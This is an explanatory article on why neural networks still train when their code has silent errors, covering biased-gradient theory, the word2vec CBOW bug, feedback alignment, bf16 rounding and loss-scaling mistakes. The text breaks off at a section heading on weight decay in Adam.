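# Why neural networks train successfully despite implementation errors

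## What a training run does and where errors enter it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a probability for each of several labels. Training sets the weights. A program runs the network on examples, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, changes every weight slightly to bring the outputs closer to those answers, and repeats this thousands or millions of times.

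The training program is ordinary code, and people make mistakes in it. Some mistakes stop the run at once, but others let it continue. The measured error still falls and the finished network does its job more or less well, so nobody has a reason to look for a fault. Why training can still succeed depends on which part of the run the mistake affects.

### One training step

For example, a small network might classify photographs of road arrows. Each photograph is labeled "left" or "right", and the network has to give a probability for each label.

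At the start of a training step, the program loads a batch of photographs, say 32, with their labels, and turns the pixels into numbers. Often it also alters the pictures at random, for example by cropping or brightening them, so that the network trains on more varied pictures than the collection contains. This is called data augmentation.

Then the program computes the predictions. The network's first layer multiplies the pixel values by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. The next layer does the same with the results, and so on until the last layer produces two probabilities that add up to one.

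The program computes the loss, a single number that is higher when the predictions are worse. For classifiers, the loss for each example is usually −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct label. This loss is close to 0 when p is close to 1, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 4.6 when p is 0.01. The program averages these losses over the batch.

The program then uses the loss to compute the gradient, which is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. A slope of 3 means that raising the weight by a tiny amount raises the loss by three times that amount. The standard method is backpropagation, which Ng (2011) describes in *Sparse autoencoder*, a set of Stanford lecture notes. The program starts from the error at the output and works back through the layers, computing how much each unit contributed to that error.

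The step ends with the update, the change to the weights. Moving against the gradient lowers the loss fastest, so the simplest rule is

w ← w − γg

where g is the slope for weight w and γ is a small positive number, the learning rate. With a random example or batch at each step, this is stochastic gradient descent. Many runs use a more elaborate rule, such as Adam, which also adjusts the size of each weight's step to the recent size of its gradients. The general name for such a rule is an optimizer.

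A network with one weight is small enough to work through by hand. Let x be a number computed from the photograph, and let the probability of "right" be p = 1/(1 + e^(−wx)). Suppose w starts at 0 and the photograph shows a right arrow, with x = 2. Then p is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. The slope is (p − 1)x = −1, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the weight moves from 0 to 0.1. For the same photograph, p is now 0.55 and the loss is 0.598. Training a real network involves the same arithmetic for millions or billions of weights at once.

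No part of this loop checks whether the computation is correct. If the code that computes g contains a mistake, the program still subtracts the result.

### The intended and the coded objective

The developers want the arrow classifier to give the right label to photographs that cameras will take next year. This is the intended objective, the quantity they want the model to be good at. The program minimizes the average of −log p over the photographs in the training set, as the loading code delivers and labels them. This is the coded objective, the quantity the program actually minimizes or maximizes.

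Even when the code is correct, the loss that training minimizes differs from the goal, which is to label new photographs correctly. One reason is that future photographs aren't available during training. In statistical terms, one would like to average the loss over the unknown distribution of all examples, but can only average it over a sample (Bottou, 2012, *Stochastic Gradient Descent Tricks*). Another reason is that accuracy is a poor guide for small steps. A tiny change in one weight usually changes no decision, so the slope of accuracy is zero nearly everywhere, and training uses a smooth loss instead.

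For this reason Bottou recommends tracking two numbers during a run. The training cost is the criterion that the algorithm optimizes. The validation error is the performance measure of interest, such as the share of wrong labels, computed on held-out data (examples not used for training).

People usually call a run successful when they see some mix of three signs: the loss has fallen and levelled off, accuracy on held-out data is good or at least better than a simpler model's, and the outputs look plausible to someone who reads or views them. *Practical Methodology*, a chapter of the 2016 textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, urges developers to look at the outputs as well as the scores, because a bug in the evaluation code can make a bad system score well.

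*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check the training of large language models, which learn to predict text in small pieces called tokens. According to the paper, a falling loss shows that the model is fitting the tokens it receives. It does not show whether those were the right tokens, whether the weights were loaded and exported intact, or whether each update followed the recipe.

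### Silent errors

In most software, a mistake stops the program or shows in its output. *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (Karpathy, 2019) gives common examples: a function receives an integer where it needed a string, a key does not exist, or two lists have different lengths. Developers can also test a single function because they know what it should return. Ordinary programs can still fail silently. For example, a payroll program with the wrong tax rate runs without an error message, but an accountant can find the mistake by working out one payslip by hand.

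Errors in a training program are hard to detect from its output. *Practical Methodology* gives the example of a network that reaches 5% test error on a new classification task. It is hard to tell whether that is the expected result or a sign that something is wrong, because people use machine learning where they cannot specify the right behaviour themselves.

A silent error is a mistake in code, data handling or configuration that changes the result without causing a crash or a warning. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) uses nearly the same definition for faults in frameworks, the shared software on which developers build their training programs. Such faults are awkward for users, who tend to suspect their own code first.

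Wen and colleagues found a clear example of a loading error in autumn 2026, when they loaded gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, for further training. The loading code transposed a weight matrix in each of the model's 32 experts, which are parallel sub-networks, swapping the matrix's rows and columns. The matrices are square, so transposing them did not change their shape and no shape check failed. The run started at a loss of 17.08, when a correct load would have given 1.48. This was worse than an even guess over the model's vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, which would give a loss of roughly 12. The loss then fell, and the run passed the checks for stable training, which did not cover the value of the loss. Anyone who knew the correct starting loss would have caught the error immediately, but it would have been harder to detect from the shape of the curve alone.

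### Early remarks on the problem

Ng warned students in his 2011 notes that backpropagation is hard to debug because many slightly wrong versions of it learn something that looks "surprisingly reasonable", though they do worse than a correct version. One of his examples is an off-by-one indexing error that leaves some layers of weights untrained.

Bottou described the same thing a year later. When the gradients are slightly incorrect, training often works slowly and erratically, and many users had come to believe that this was normal for the method. For twenty years people had asked Bottou how to set the learning rate for a program that was training badly. Bottou told them to leave the learning rate alone and check the gradients, because those who ask usually have incorrect ones. The errors tend to appear only under peculiar conditions, and Bottou wrote that it was not uncommon to find them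 in code "that has been quietly used for years".

Both authors recommend testing the gradient by changing one weight by a tiny amount, computing the loss again, and comparing the change in loss with what the gradient predicts. This test does not involve reading the code. In the one-weight example above, the slope at w = 0 is −1, so raising w to 0.0001 should lower the loss by about 0.0001. If the loss falls by half that, the gradient code is wrong. *Corrected CBOW Performs as well as Skip-gram* (İrsoy, Benton and Stratos, 2020) quoted Bottou's remark when reporting a wrong gradient in word2vec, a widely used program for turning words into vectors, and noted that this test would have exposed the error.

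By then most developers relied on frameworks to derive gradients, and the mistakes that people reported lay increasingly elsewhere. Karpathy listed several. In one, augmentation code mirrors a picture left to right, but the programmer forgot to change the label to match, so in the arrow classifier a right arrow is now labeled "left". In another, a command that rearranges an array mixes up its dimensions, and data from one example in the batch leaks into the prediction for another. Karpathy reported that in both cases the network may still train tolerably well, for reasons a later section explains. He wrote that a misconfigured network will usually "train but silently work a bit worse".

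More recent collections of bugs show the same pattern. *torchtest2* (2026) presents a tool that examines a model before training starts, and reports that the tool could not detect most of the real silent bugs considered in the paper. These bugs were outside the model, in the training loop, the data pipeline, the framework or the code that distributes training across processors. In one, the program shuffled inputs and labels independently.

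The update can still go wrong when a framework supplies the gradient code. In *the bug that taught me more about PyTorch*, Simon (2025) describes a small network, made of an encoder layer and a decoder layer, whose loss stopped falling too early. Simon spent days trying other learning rates and rewriting the loss function, much as Bottou's correspondents had done, before looking at the weights. The decoder's weights were changing, but the encoder's had stayed exactly at their starting values, although their gradients were present and large. The cause was a fault in the PyTorch framework's code for Apple's graphics processors. For weights with a certain layout in memory, the code computed results for the Adam optimizer but wrote them to a temporary location instead of the intended one, without giving an error message.

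### Sorting errors by what they change

*LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (Zhang, Xiao et al., 2026) sorts silent bugs by symptom: wrong outputs, wrong gradients, results that differ between two kinds of processor, and models that change when saved and reloaded. This helps testers know what to look for, but it is less useful for explaining why training succeeds despite errors, because the same symptom can have causes that affect training quite differently. Poor accuracy, for example, may come from updates that are too small or from wrong labels. More training may help if the updates are too small but make accuracy worse if the labels are wrong.

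For that purpose it is better to ask what the error changes. The examples in the table all concern the arrow classifier.

| What the error changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The update | The program computes correct slopes but applies them to only some of the layers. |
| The scale | It adds up the slopes from 32 photographs and does not divide by 32. |
| The function computed | It mirrors pictures on the way into the network, or mixes pixels from one photograph into the prediction for another. |
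| The labels or rewards | Annotators marked one arrow in ten the wrong way round. |
| The information available | The file name, which contains the word "left" or "right", reaches the network along with the pixels. |
| The objective | A faulty filter drops every right arrow from the loss, so the program minimizes the loss on left arrows alone. |

Rewards share a row with labels because they play the same role in reinforcement learning, where the program scores the model's answer instead of comparing it with a stored one. The mirrored pictures could also go in that row, since their labels no longer fit. They are listed with the faults in the function because the mismatch follows a fixed rule, which affects what a network can do about it.

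The following sections take the rows in order, roughly from the errors closest to the arithmetic of the step to those farthest from it. When the update or its scale is wrong, the program may still have the objective the developers intended but minimize it badly. In the last row, the coded objective is itself wrong, so the program can minimize it perfectly and still not do what the developers intended. For example, Wen and colleagues found that the code that prepared conversations for training GLM-5.3-Flash, another language model, left the token that ends a reply out of the loss. The loss fell as usual because the rest of each conversation still counted, but the model got no training in when to stop.

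## Wrong gradients that still lower the loss

The loss can still fall when the gradient code is wrong, because the steepest way down is only one of many. On a hillside, a small step in any direction less than 90 degrees from the steepest descent still loses some height, and the same is true in a space with one dimension for every weight.

### The descent condition

Let w stand for all the weights together, f(w) for the loss, g for the correct gradient and u for the vector that the program computes in its place. One step takes the weights from w to w − γu. The effect on the loss depends on how quickly the slopes change along the way, so proofs usually assume a limit on that. Ajalloeian and Stich (2020), in *On the Convergence of SGD with Biased Gradients*, use the standard one. A loss is smooth, with constant L, if for any two settings of the weights w and z

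f(z) ≤ f(w) + g·(z − w) + (L/2)‖z − w‖²

The dot is the product of two vectors (multiply matching entries and add up the results), and ‖ ‖ is a vector's length. The first two terms on the right extend the slope at w in a straight line. The last term limits how far the loss can rise above that line. Putting w − γu in place of z gives

f(w − γu) ≤ f(w) − γ(g·u) + (L/2)γ²‖u‖²

If g·u is positive, the middle term lowers the loss in proportion to the learning rate γ, while the last term can raise it only in proportion to γ². The loss must therefore fall when γ is below 2(g·u)/(L‖u‖²). The product g·u is positive exactly when the angle between u and the gradient g is less than 90 degrees, in which case the update is called a descent direction.

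The fall in the loss that the inequality guarantees also depends on the angle θ between u and g. With the best choice of γ, it is cos²θ · ‖g‖²/(2L). An update that is 35 degrees off keeps about two thirds of the fall guaranteed at θ = 0, one that is 60 degrees off keeps a quarter, and one that is 80 degrees off keeps 3%. A program can therefore compute a direction that is quite wrong and still train, though more slowly.

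The points above apply to a single step. Whether thousands of these steps reach a minimum of the loss depends on how the error in the gradient changes as the correct gradient shrinks.

### Errors that slow training and errors that move its end point

Ajalloeian and Stich write the computed vector as the sum of three parts:

u = g + b + n

The noise n averages out to zero. It covers, for example, the chance differences between one batch of examples and the next. The bias b does not average out, and this is the part that a coding mistake usually adds. They assume a limit on its size:

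‖b‖² ≤ m‖g‖² + ζ²

The number m, between 0 and 1, measures the part of the error that grows and shrinks with the gradient. The constant ζ² measures a part that can stay the same size however small the gradient becomes. For a small enough learning rate, they prove that the expected change in the loss over one step is at most

−(γ/2)(1 − m)‖g‖² + (γ/2)ζ² + (γ²/2)Lσ²

where σ² is the part of the noise that does not depend on the gradient.

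If the error is purely proportional, ζ² is zero. The bias is then always shorter than the gradient, so it can never turn the update by 90 degrees or more, and it is zero wherever the gradient is zero. Training still reaches a stationary point, where all the slopes are zero, but it takes about 1/(1 − m) times as many steps, or 1/(1 − m)² times as many when noise is the main obstacle. With m = 0.5, this means twice or four times as many steps.

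A constant error does little harm at first, when the gradient is much larger than the error. Near the minimum, the gradient becomes smaller than the error, which then determines where the weights go. Lowering the learning rate reduces the noise term relative to the others, because that term contains γ². It does not help against the constant error, because the progress term and the ζ² term both contain γ and shrink together.

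The loss (x² + y²)/2, with weights x and y, illustrates both cases. Its gradient is (x, y) and its minimum is at x = 0, y = 0. One faulty program computes the gradient as (5x, y), and another computes it as (x + 0.5, y). All three runs in the table start at x = 1, y = 1 with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Steps | Loss with (x, y), correct | Loss with (5x, y) | Loss with (x + 0.5, y) |
|---|---|---|---|
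| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.122 | 0.061 | 0.061 |
| 20 | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.058 |
| 50 | 0.00003 | 0.00001 | 0.121 |

The program with (5x, y) halves x at every step and multiplies y by 0.9, so both go to zero. It is faster than the correct program at this learning rate. But x grows without limit if the learning rate exceeds 0.4, while the correct gradient works up to 2.

The program with (x + 0.5, y) stops at x = −0.5, where x + 0.5 is zero. Its loss falls to about 0.04 on the way, then rises to 0.125. The vector (x + 0.5, y) is the exact gradient of another loss, ((x + 0.5)² + y²)/2, so the program minimizes that loss instead of the intended one. After ten steps, the two faulty runs have the same loss, half that of the correct run, so nobody could identify the correct program by comparing losses at that point.

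Ajalloeian and Stich's theorem applies to the program with (5x, y) once its output is rescaled. Without rescaling, the bias is (4x, 0), which can be four times as long as the gradient, so m would have to be 16, which is over the limit. A factor common to all entries only changes the learning rate, so one can move it into γ before applying the bound. Dividing by 3 gives (5x/3, y/3) with a learning rate three times as large. The bias is then (2x/3, −2y/3), exactly two thirds as long as the gradient, so m is 4/9, which is within the limit.

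*A Guide Through the Zoo of Biased SGD* (Demidovich, Sokolov and colleagues, 2023) compares the assumptions that different proofs make about wrong gradients and finds that a limit on the size of the bias is stricter than necessary. It instead requires that g·u, on average, is at least some positive multiple of ‖g‖² minus a constant, and it caps the length of u. Every update that meets Ajalloeian and Stich's limit also meets these requirements, but the paper gives a counterexample to the reverse. Tripling every slope, for example, breaks the limit because the bias is twice as long as the gradient, but it meets the new requirements because the update still points in the right direction and its length stays within the cap. The condition on g·u also rules out a gradient with its sign reversed, which the cap on length alone would allow.

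A constant error can shift the end point, and it can also drive x away from the minimum forever. Ajalloeian and Stich give the example of a loss that equals |x| when x is above 1 or below −1 and is rounded off in between. To the right of 1, its slope is 1. If a program subtracts 2 from every slope, the computed slope there is −1, so any x that starts there keeps moving right, away from the minimum.

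They also tested this on a least-squares problem with ten weights. When they added a constant to every gradient, the loss levelled off where the formula predicts. When they added noise as well, a small constant error made no visible difference, because the noise already kept the loss above the level at which the error would have shown. Training on small random batches is noisy in the same way, so it can hide a small constant error.

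In another experiment they deliberately discarded most of the gradient while training ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each layer they kept only the 1% of gradient entries with the largest values and set the rest to zero, which is a proportional error with m as high as 0.99. The training error still fell to the same level as with the full gradient, though it took longer. Training was much slower when they kept a random 1% instead. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method, which a developer unaware of an error would do only by accident.

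### A seven-year-old bug in word2vec

For years, people used word2vec with a mistake of this kind, the wrong gradient mentioned in the previous section. Word2vec appeared in 2013 and offers two ways to turn words into vectors. Continuous bag-of-words (CBOW) averages the vectors of the words around a gap to predict the missing word. Skip-gram predicts the surrounding words from the one in the middle.

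In CBOW every word has two vectors. The program uses the source vector when the word is part of the context and the target vector when the word is a candidate for the gap. In "the dog laughed", with "dog" missing, the context words are "the" and "laughed". The program averages their source vectors to get v. It then scores v against the target vector of "dog", and against the target vectors of k words drawn at random, the negative samples. With t₀ for the target vector of the right word, t₁ to tₖ for those of the negative samples, and σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), the loss is

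−log σ(t₀·v) − Σ log σ(−tᵢ·v)

The gradient with respect to the average v is

G = (σ(t₀·v) − 1)t₀ + Σ σ(tᵢ·v)tᵢ

If there are C context words, moving one of their vectors moves the average by only 1/C as much, so the correct gradient for each context vector is G/C, where G is the gradient with respect to the average. The released program used G instead, as did the Gensim library and Facebook's fastText in its default setting. With five context words, each context vector moved five times as far as it should have, while the target vectors moved by the right amount.

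İrsoy and colleagues prove that this is still a descent direction for the loss on the current stretch of text. The faulty vector is the correct gradient with some entries multiplied by C. Its dot product with the correct gradient is a sum of squares, each multiplied by a positive number, so it is positive whenever the gradient is not zero. The same argument covers any mistake that multiplies entries of the gradient by positive factors.

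They also calculate the angle. If the gradient has the same length for every word vector involved, the cosine of the angle between the faulty and the correct gradient is

(C² + k + 1) / √((C³ + k + 1)(C + k + 1))

For 5 context words and 5 negative samples, the cosine is 31/√(131 × 11), or 0.82, an angle of about 35 degrees. It stays at 0.68 or above for any number of context words and up to 20 negative samples. İrsoy and colleagues suggest that this may be why the bug went unnoticed.

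The faulty update also needs a smaller learning rate. Under the same assumption of equal lengths, the largest safe rate for the faulty vector is 31/131, or about a quarter, of the rate for the correct one. İrsoy and colleagues tried four rates for each version and settled on 0.025 for Gensim's faulty CBOW and 0.075 for the corrected one. The blog post *Ten Year Old Bug?* by koaning quotes their explanation that smaller steps are more likely to lower the loss when the direction is wrong but still downhill. Gensim's default was already 0.025, so its users had a suitable rate without knowing about the mistake.

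Besides slowing training, the bug gave wide contexts more influence on the source vectors than narrow ones, because word2vec draws the context width at random for each word and C therefore varies. Over a whole text, the updates then balance at a point that may not be a stationary point of the intended loss. In Ajalloeian and Stich's terms, part of the error is constant. The source vectors also grew longer as the maximum width increased. Long vectors produce extreme scores, where σ is nearly flat and learning almost stops.

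İrsoy and colleagues trained the vectors on all of Wikipedia. The first two rows of the table compare their own program with and without the fix. In the other rows, the faulty vectors come from Gensim. All the skip-gram scores come from their own program, and higher scores are better.

| Test | Faulty CBOW | Corrected CBOW | Skip-gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five word-similarity and analogy tests | 64.7 | 68.9 | 66.0 |
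| Rare words, one of the five | 39.9 | 45.5 | 43.8 |
| Finding names in news text | 84.4 | 87.8 | 88.2 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 86.7 | 85.3 | 84.5 |
| Whether a sentence answers a question | 70.7 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another, in unfamiliar genres | 66.9 | 68.6 | 67.7 |

The fix clearly helps on the word tests and in finding names. The results on the sentence tasks are mixed, and İrsoy and colleagues write that it is unclear which version is better. Each sentence task adds a large network on top of the word vectors, and they suspect that this network overfitted. With a much larger body of web text, the gain on the word tests shrank from 4.2 points to 1.5.

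These scores show why people misread the bug. The creators of word2vec reported that CBOW trained quickly but gave worse vectors than skip-gram. Other researchers, including Stratos, who later helped write the correction, found the same in 2014 and 2015. The finding should have been surprising, since the two methods lead to very similar weight updates. But CBOW trained without trouble and gave useful vectors, so a shortfall of a few points looked like a property of the method. Repeating the experiment could not expose the mistake as long as the popular libraries shared it.

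The belief mattered in practice because skip-gram takes more than three times as long to train as CBOW. But it was not universal, and a 2018 study of fastText vectors in many languages found that CBOW did better than skip-gram with tuned settings and training text from the web, even though fastText's CBOW has the same fault by default. Several users had reported the missing division to the maintainers of Gensim and fastText before the paper appeared.

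### Random weights in the backward pass

The CBOW bug gets the size of some slopes wrong but every sign right. Training can survive a much larger error. At each layer, backpropagation multiplies the error signal by that layer's own weights. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2014), in *Random feedback weights support learning in deep neural networks*, replaced those weights with fixed random numbers in the backward pass only, and called the method feedback alignment. Backpropagation seems impossible in a brain because neurons would need information about the strengths of one another's connections, and the researchers wanted to find out whether learning could work without that information.

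The random backward weights are initially unrelated to the forward weights. Two random vectors with many entries are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the updates to the hidden layer start at about 90 degrees to the correct ones. In experiments by Lillicrap and colleagues, this angle soon shrank. The backward weights were fixed, so the change must have come from the forward weights.

A network with two weights shows how this happens. Let the output be d·a·x, where x is the input, a is the first weight and d is the second, and let e be the target minus the output. Backpropagation changes a in proportion to d·e·x. Feedback alignment uses a random number r instead of d, so it changes a in proportion to r·e·x. Both methods change d in proportion to a·e·x.

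Suppose x and the target are both 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and both weights start at 0. If r is 1, the first step moves a to 0.1 and leaves d at 0. The second step moves a to 0.2 and d to 0.01. If r is −1, the same two steps take a to −0.2 and d to −0.01. In both cases d takes the sign of r, because r determines the sign of a, and a determines the sign of d's update. From then on r·e·x has the same sign as d·e·x, so the random backward weight moves a in the right direction. Lillicrap and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the same process brings the error to zero in larger linear networks. Even the two-weight network goes the wrong way from a small region of starting points, but starting near zero avoids it.

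The researchers tested feedback alignment, which uses random backward weights, on MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. Their network had one hidden layer of 1,000 units. Averaged over 20 runs, the error on test images was 2.1% with feedback alignment and 2.4% with backpropagation, so the two methods were about equally good on this task. The slightly lower error is not evidence that random weights are better, because the researchers chose the scale of those weights by trial and error and set some other values by looking at test results. When they removed half of the forward and half of the backward connections at random, feedback alignment still had an error of 2.4%.

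A programmer who used the wrong matrix in the backward pass of a small network would be running feedback alignment by accident, and couldn't tell from the network's accuracy. Ng's students, who wrote their own backpropagation code, could have made this mistake.

The method works much less well in deep networks for images. In *Feedback Alignment in Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018), Moskovitz, Litwin-Kumar and Abbott compared it with backpropagation in convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. ImageNet, the hardest of their tests, is a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The last column of the table shows results for a variant whose backward weights have the same signs as the forward ones but different sizes.

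| Test error (%) | Backpropagation | Random backward weights | Matching signs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-10, smaller network | 17.2 | 26.6 | 17.7 |
| CIFAR-10, nine convolutional layers | 11.0 | 35.6 | 12.6 |
| ImageNet, nine convolutional layers | 45.5 | 94.5 | 54.4 |

The deeper network did better on CIFAR-10 than the smaller one when trained with backpropagation, but worse with random backward weights. Moskovitz and colleagues measured the angles and found that the layers near the output partially aligned while the lower layers did not. The sizes can also diverge, because the error signal passes through one fixed random matrix per layer and a mismatch in scale multiplies with depth. Matching the signs brought the angle in all layers below 90 degrees and recovered most of the lost accuracy.

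As a control, they trained networks with ordinary backpropagation but added enough random noise to the error signals to keep them about 45 degrees from the correct ones throughout training. The networks' error rates were 11.0% on CIFAR-10 and 46.0% on ImageNet, almost the same as without noise. Fresh noise at every step averages out, as n does in Ajalloeian and Stich's formula, but a fixed random matrix distorts the error signals in the same way each time. So the angle at a single step is not enough to predict how much a gradient error will hurt performance.

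Chu and Bacho (2023), in *Random Feedback Alignment Algorithms to train Neural Networks*, question whether alignment drives the learning. They show that an angle below 90 degrees is approximately the condition for a solution to be stable, meaning that the random updates do not push the weights away from it. Alignment is therefore necessary for good results but not sufficient, and in some of their simulations accuracy was poor despite high alignment. They suspect that the weights wander until they reach a solution that is stable under the faulty rule, and that alignment is a side effect.

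One of their experiments fits this account. They trained two networks on the handwritten digits, one with each method, and after 25,000 steps copied the weights from one to the other. Backpropagation could continue from the weights found by feedback alignment. When feedback alignment started from the weights found by backpropagation, accuracy dropped immediately and the weights moved away. Their tests used small networks without convolutions, so the dispute over the mechanism remains open for larger ones. Whatever the mechanism, a faulty update rule can find good solutions yet move away from those found by the correct rule.

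### Replacing the slopes of the activation functions

The backward pass also multiplies the error signal by the slope of each unit's activation function, the nonlinear function applied to the weighted sum. In *Breaking the Conventional Forward-Backward Tie in Neural Networks*, Troiano, Gissi and colleagues (2025) replace these slopes with the constant 1, a simple shape such as a rectangle, or random values between 0 and 1. They argue that the slope affects only the size of the update, not its direction, so any positive number works.

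The argument holds exactly for one unit and one example, but not in general. Suppose two units send contributions of 3 and −2 back to a unit in the layer below, for a sum of 1. If the program halves the first contribution, the sum becomes −0.5 and the lower unit moves the wrong way, even though both factors, 0.5 and 1, are positive. The same problem can occur in a batch, because changing the factor for one photograph changes its weight relative to the others. Positive factors therefore make a descent direction plausible in a deep network but do not guarantee it.

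In the simplest case, a better explanation for why the method works is that it replaces one sensible loss with another. Troiano and colleagues trained a single logistic unit, the same function as the one-weight arrow classifier, and found that a constant slope did as well as the correct one or slightly better. With a squared-error loss, setting the slope to 1 gives the update (p − target)x, which is the exact gradient of the −log p loss that classifiers normally use.

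The results depend heavily on the learning rate in networks with more layers. Troiano and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, on handwritten digits, where random guessing gives about 10% accuracy. All their figures are averages over 20 runs.

- With logistic activations, a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.01, the correct slopes gave 11.7%, a constant gave 90.2% and a rectangle 97.7%. At a learning rate of 0.1, the correct slopes reached 98.1%.
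- With ReLU, a function that passes positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, the correct slopes gave up to 98.8%. The constant 1 gave about 98% at low learning rates and collapsed to 11% at rates of 0.05 and above.
- With ReLU and random slopes, accuracy reached 95.2%, but at a batch size of 32 it fell to 10% once the learning rate rose to 0.01. When the slopes were random only for positive inputs and zero for negative ones, accuracy rose to 98.3%.

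The first result is weak evidence in favour of wrong slopes. The slope of the logistic function is never more than 0.25, and the backward pass multiplies one such slope per layer, so the correct gradient produces tiny steps at low learning rates. Larger slopes make the steps bigger, but so does a higher learning rate. The result with random slopes is more informative, because the network still learned even though the sizes of the slopes were meaningless, and it learned best when the pattern of zeros was right. A ReLU unit that is switched off has no effect on the output, so an update through it has no basis in the loss. These networks are small by current standards, and Troiano and colleagues leave larger architectures to future work.

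### Two cases from 2026

Even when a framework derives the gradient, it still has to combine gradients from many processors and use the result to update the weights. Wen and colleagues used Plumbline to check training runs at Amazon and found errors in both steps.

The first case involved DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight language model. To train large models, developers often divide each layer among several processors. Each processor then has only part of some gradients, so the program has to add up the parts and give every processor the total. For one group of weights, which rescale certain numbers inside the attention layers, the code added up the gradients twice. After the first sum, each of the eight processors had the full total, so the second sum added eight copies of it, and these weights received eight times their correct gradient.

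Like the CBOW bug, this one multiplies some of the slopes by a positive factor and leaves the rest unchanged, so the same proof shows that the update is a descent direction. How far the update turns from the correct direction depends on the affected weights' share of the gradient's squared length. If that share were a thousandth, for example, the angle would be about 12 degrees. The factor changes with the number of processors, so the same code could be correct on one processor and wrong on eight.

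The other error happened when the program wrote the updates into the weights. To save memory, a run stored its weights only in bf16, a 16-bit number format, and updated them in place with AdamW, a variant of Adam, at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. Wen and colleagues sampled weights that a step should have changed and found that 92% had kept exactly the same value, though the loss looked normal.

The cause is rounding. A bf16 number has only about two to three significant decimal digits, and near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. An Adam step typically changes a weight by roughly the learning rate, in this case 0.000005. Adding that to 0.02 gives a result much closer to 0.02 than to the next bf16 number, so it rounds back to 0.02 and the step has no effect. With steps of this size, only weights smaller than about 0.002 change.

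The loss can still fall because the remaining 8% of the weights move in a useful direction. Ajalloeian and Stich's classifier trained with just 1% of its gradient entries, but their program chose the largest entries afresh at every step, so any weight with a persistently steep slope would eventually be updated. Rounding blocks updates according to the size of the weight, so a large weight stays fixed however many steps the run takes. As the small weights settle, a growing share of the remaining gradient belongs to weights that cannot move, and m approaches 1. Training then stops with slopes that are still nonzero, as it did in Simon's network with the frozen encoder.

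## Wrong normalization: what the optimizer cancels and what it does not

The CBOW bug multiplied some of the slopes by a wrong factor. Other mistakes multiply the loss itself, usually because the program divides by the wrong count or does not divide at all. Some of these have the same effect as changing the learning rate, and others change what the program minimizes.

### One factor for the whole loss

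Suppose the arrow classifier's program adds up the losses of 32 photographs and forgets to divide by 32. The loss and all its slopes are then 32 times too large. With c for the wrong factor, plain gradient descent makes the update

w ← w − γ(cg) = w − (cγ)g

This is the correct update with a learning rate of cγ. The minimum stays where it was, because cg is zero wherever g is zero. The only danger is that the steps become too large. On the loss (x² + y²)/2 from the previous section, a learning rate of 0.1 becomes 3.2, which is above the limit of 2, so the weights grow without bound. A developer who tries lower rates may settle on about 0.003, where the program behaves like a correct one at 0.1.

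Adam makes even this retuning unnecessary. For each weight it keeps a running average m of recent slopes and a running average v of their squares:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − γ · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Here m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ᵗ), where t is the step number. The divisions correct for both averages starting at zero. *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) recommends γ = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. It also points out that if every slope is c times too large, the ratio m̂/√v̂ does not change, because m̂ is c times too large and v̂ is c² times too large.

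At the first step m̂ equals g and v̂ equals g², so each weight moves by almost exactly γ, whatever the size of its slope. In the one-weight network, Adam moves the weight from 0 to 0.001 whether the slope is −1, the correct value, or −32, the value when the division is forgotten.

Adam does this separately for each weight, so the factor can differ between weights. According to *Unit Scaling* (2023), a paper on training with low-precision numbers, each weight's factor must be positive and the same at every step, and ε must be zero. Under those conditions, a run that gives one group of weights eight times their correct gradient, as the DeepSeek-V4-Flash code did, follows the same path as a correct run.

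### Where the cancellation fails

Real runs meet these conditions only approximately. If the factor changes during training, m adjusts within a few dozen steps, but v takes thousands. Suppose a slope is steady at 1 and a change in the number of processors multiplies it by 8. Within 20 steps, Adam's updates grow to nearly five times their normal size, and after 1,000 steps they are still 25% too large.

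The constant ε matters when slopes are tiny. With a steady slope of 10⁻⁶, which is 100 times ε, Adam's step is 99% of γ. If the program wrongly divides the loss by 1,000, the slope becomes 10⁻⁹ and the step shrinks to 9% of γ. Multiplying the loss by too large a factor does no harm here, because it makes ε less important.

Many training runs also clip gradients, which means shrinking any gradient longer than a set limit, say 1, to that limit before the optimizer uses it. Suppose an ordinary batch has a gradient of length 0.1 and an odd one has a gradient of length 10. With correct code, only the odd batch's gradient is clipped, so that batch counts ten times as much as the ordinary one. If the loss is 32 times too large, both gradients exceed the limit and the batches count equally. If the loss is 32 times too small, neither gradient is clipped and the odd batch counts a hundred times as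 much. Clipping can also make an error in one group of weights affect the others, because inflated gradients in that group increase the total length, and clipping then shrinks the gradients for all the weights.

A separate penalty term causes a more lasting change. Developers often add (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss to keep the weights small. If the wrong factor applies to the main loss alone, the total slope is

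cg + λw = c(g + (λ/c)w)

If a program multiplies the loss by c but not the L2 penalty, the gradient is cg + λw = c(g + (λ/c)w), where g is the gradient of the correctly scaled loss. Adam cancels the c in front of the bracket but not the one inside it, so the penalty is c times weaker than intended. For the loss (w − 1)²/2 with λ = 0.1, the correct program ends at w = 0.91. With c = 32 it ends at 0.997, close to the value of 1 it would reach with no penalty.

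### Weight decay in Adam

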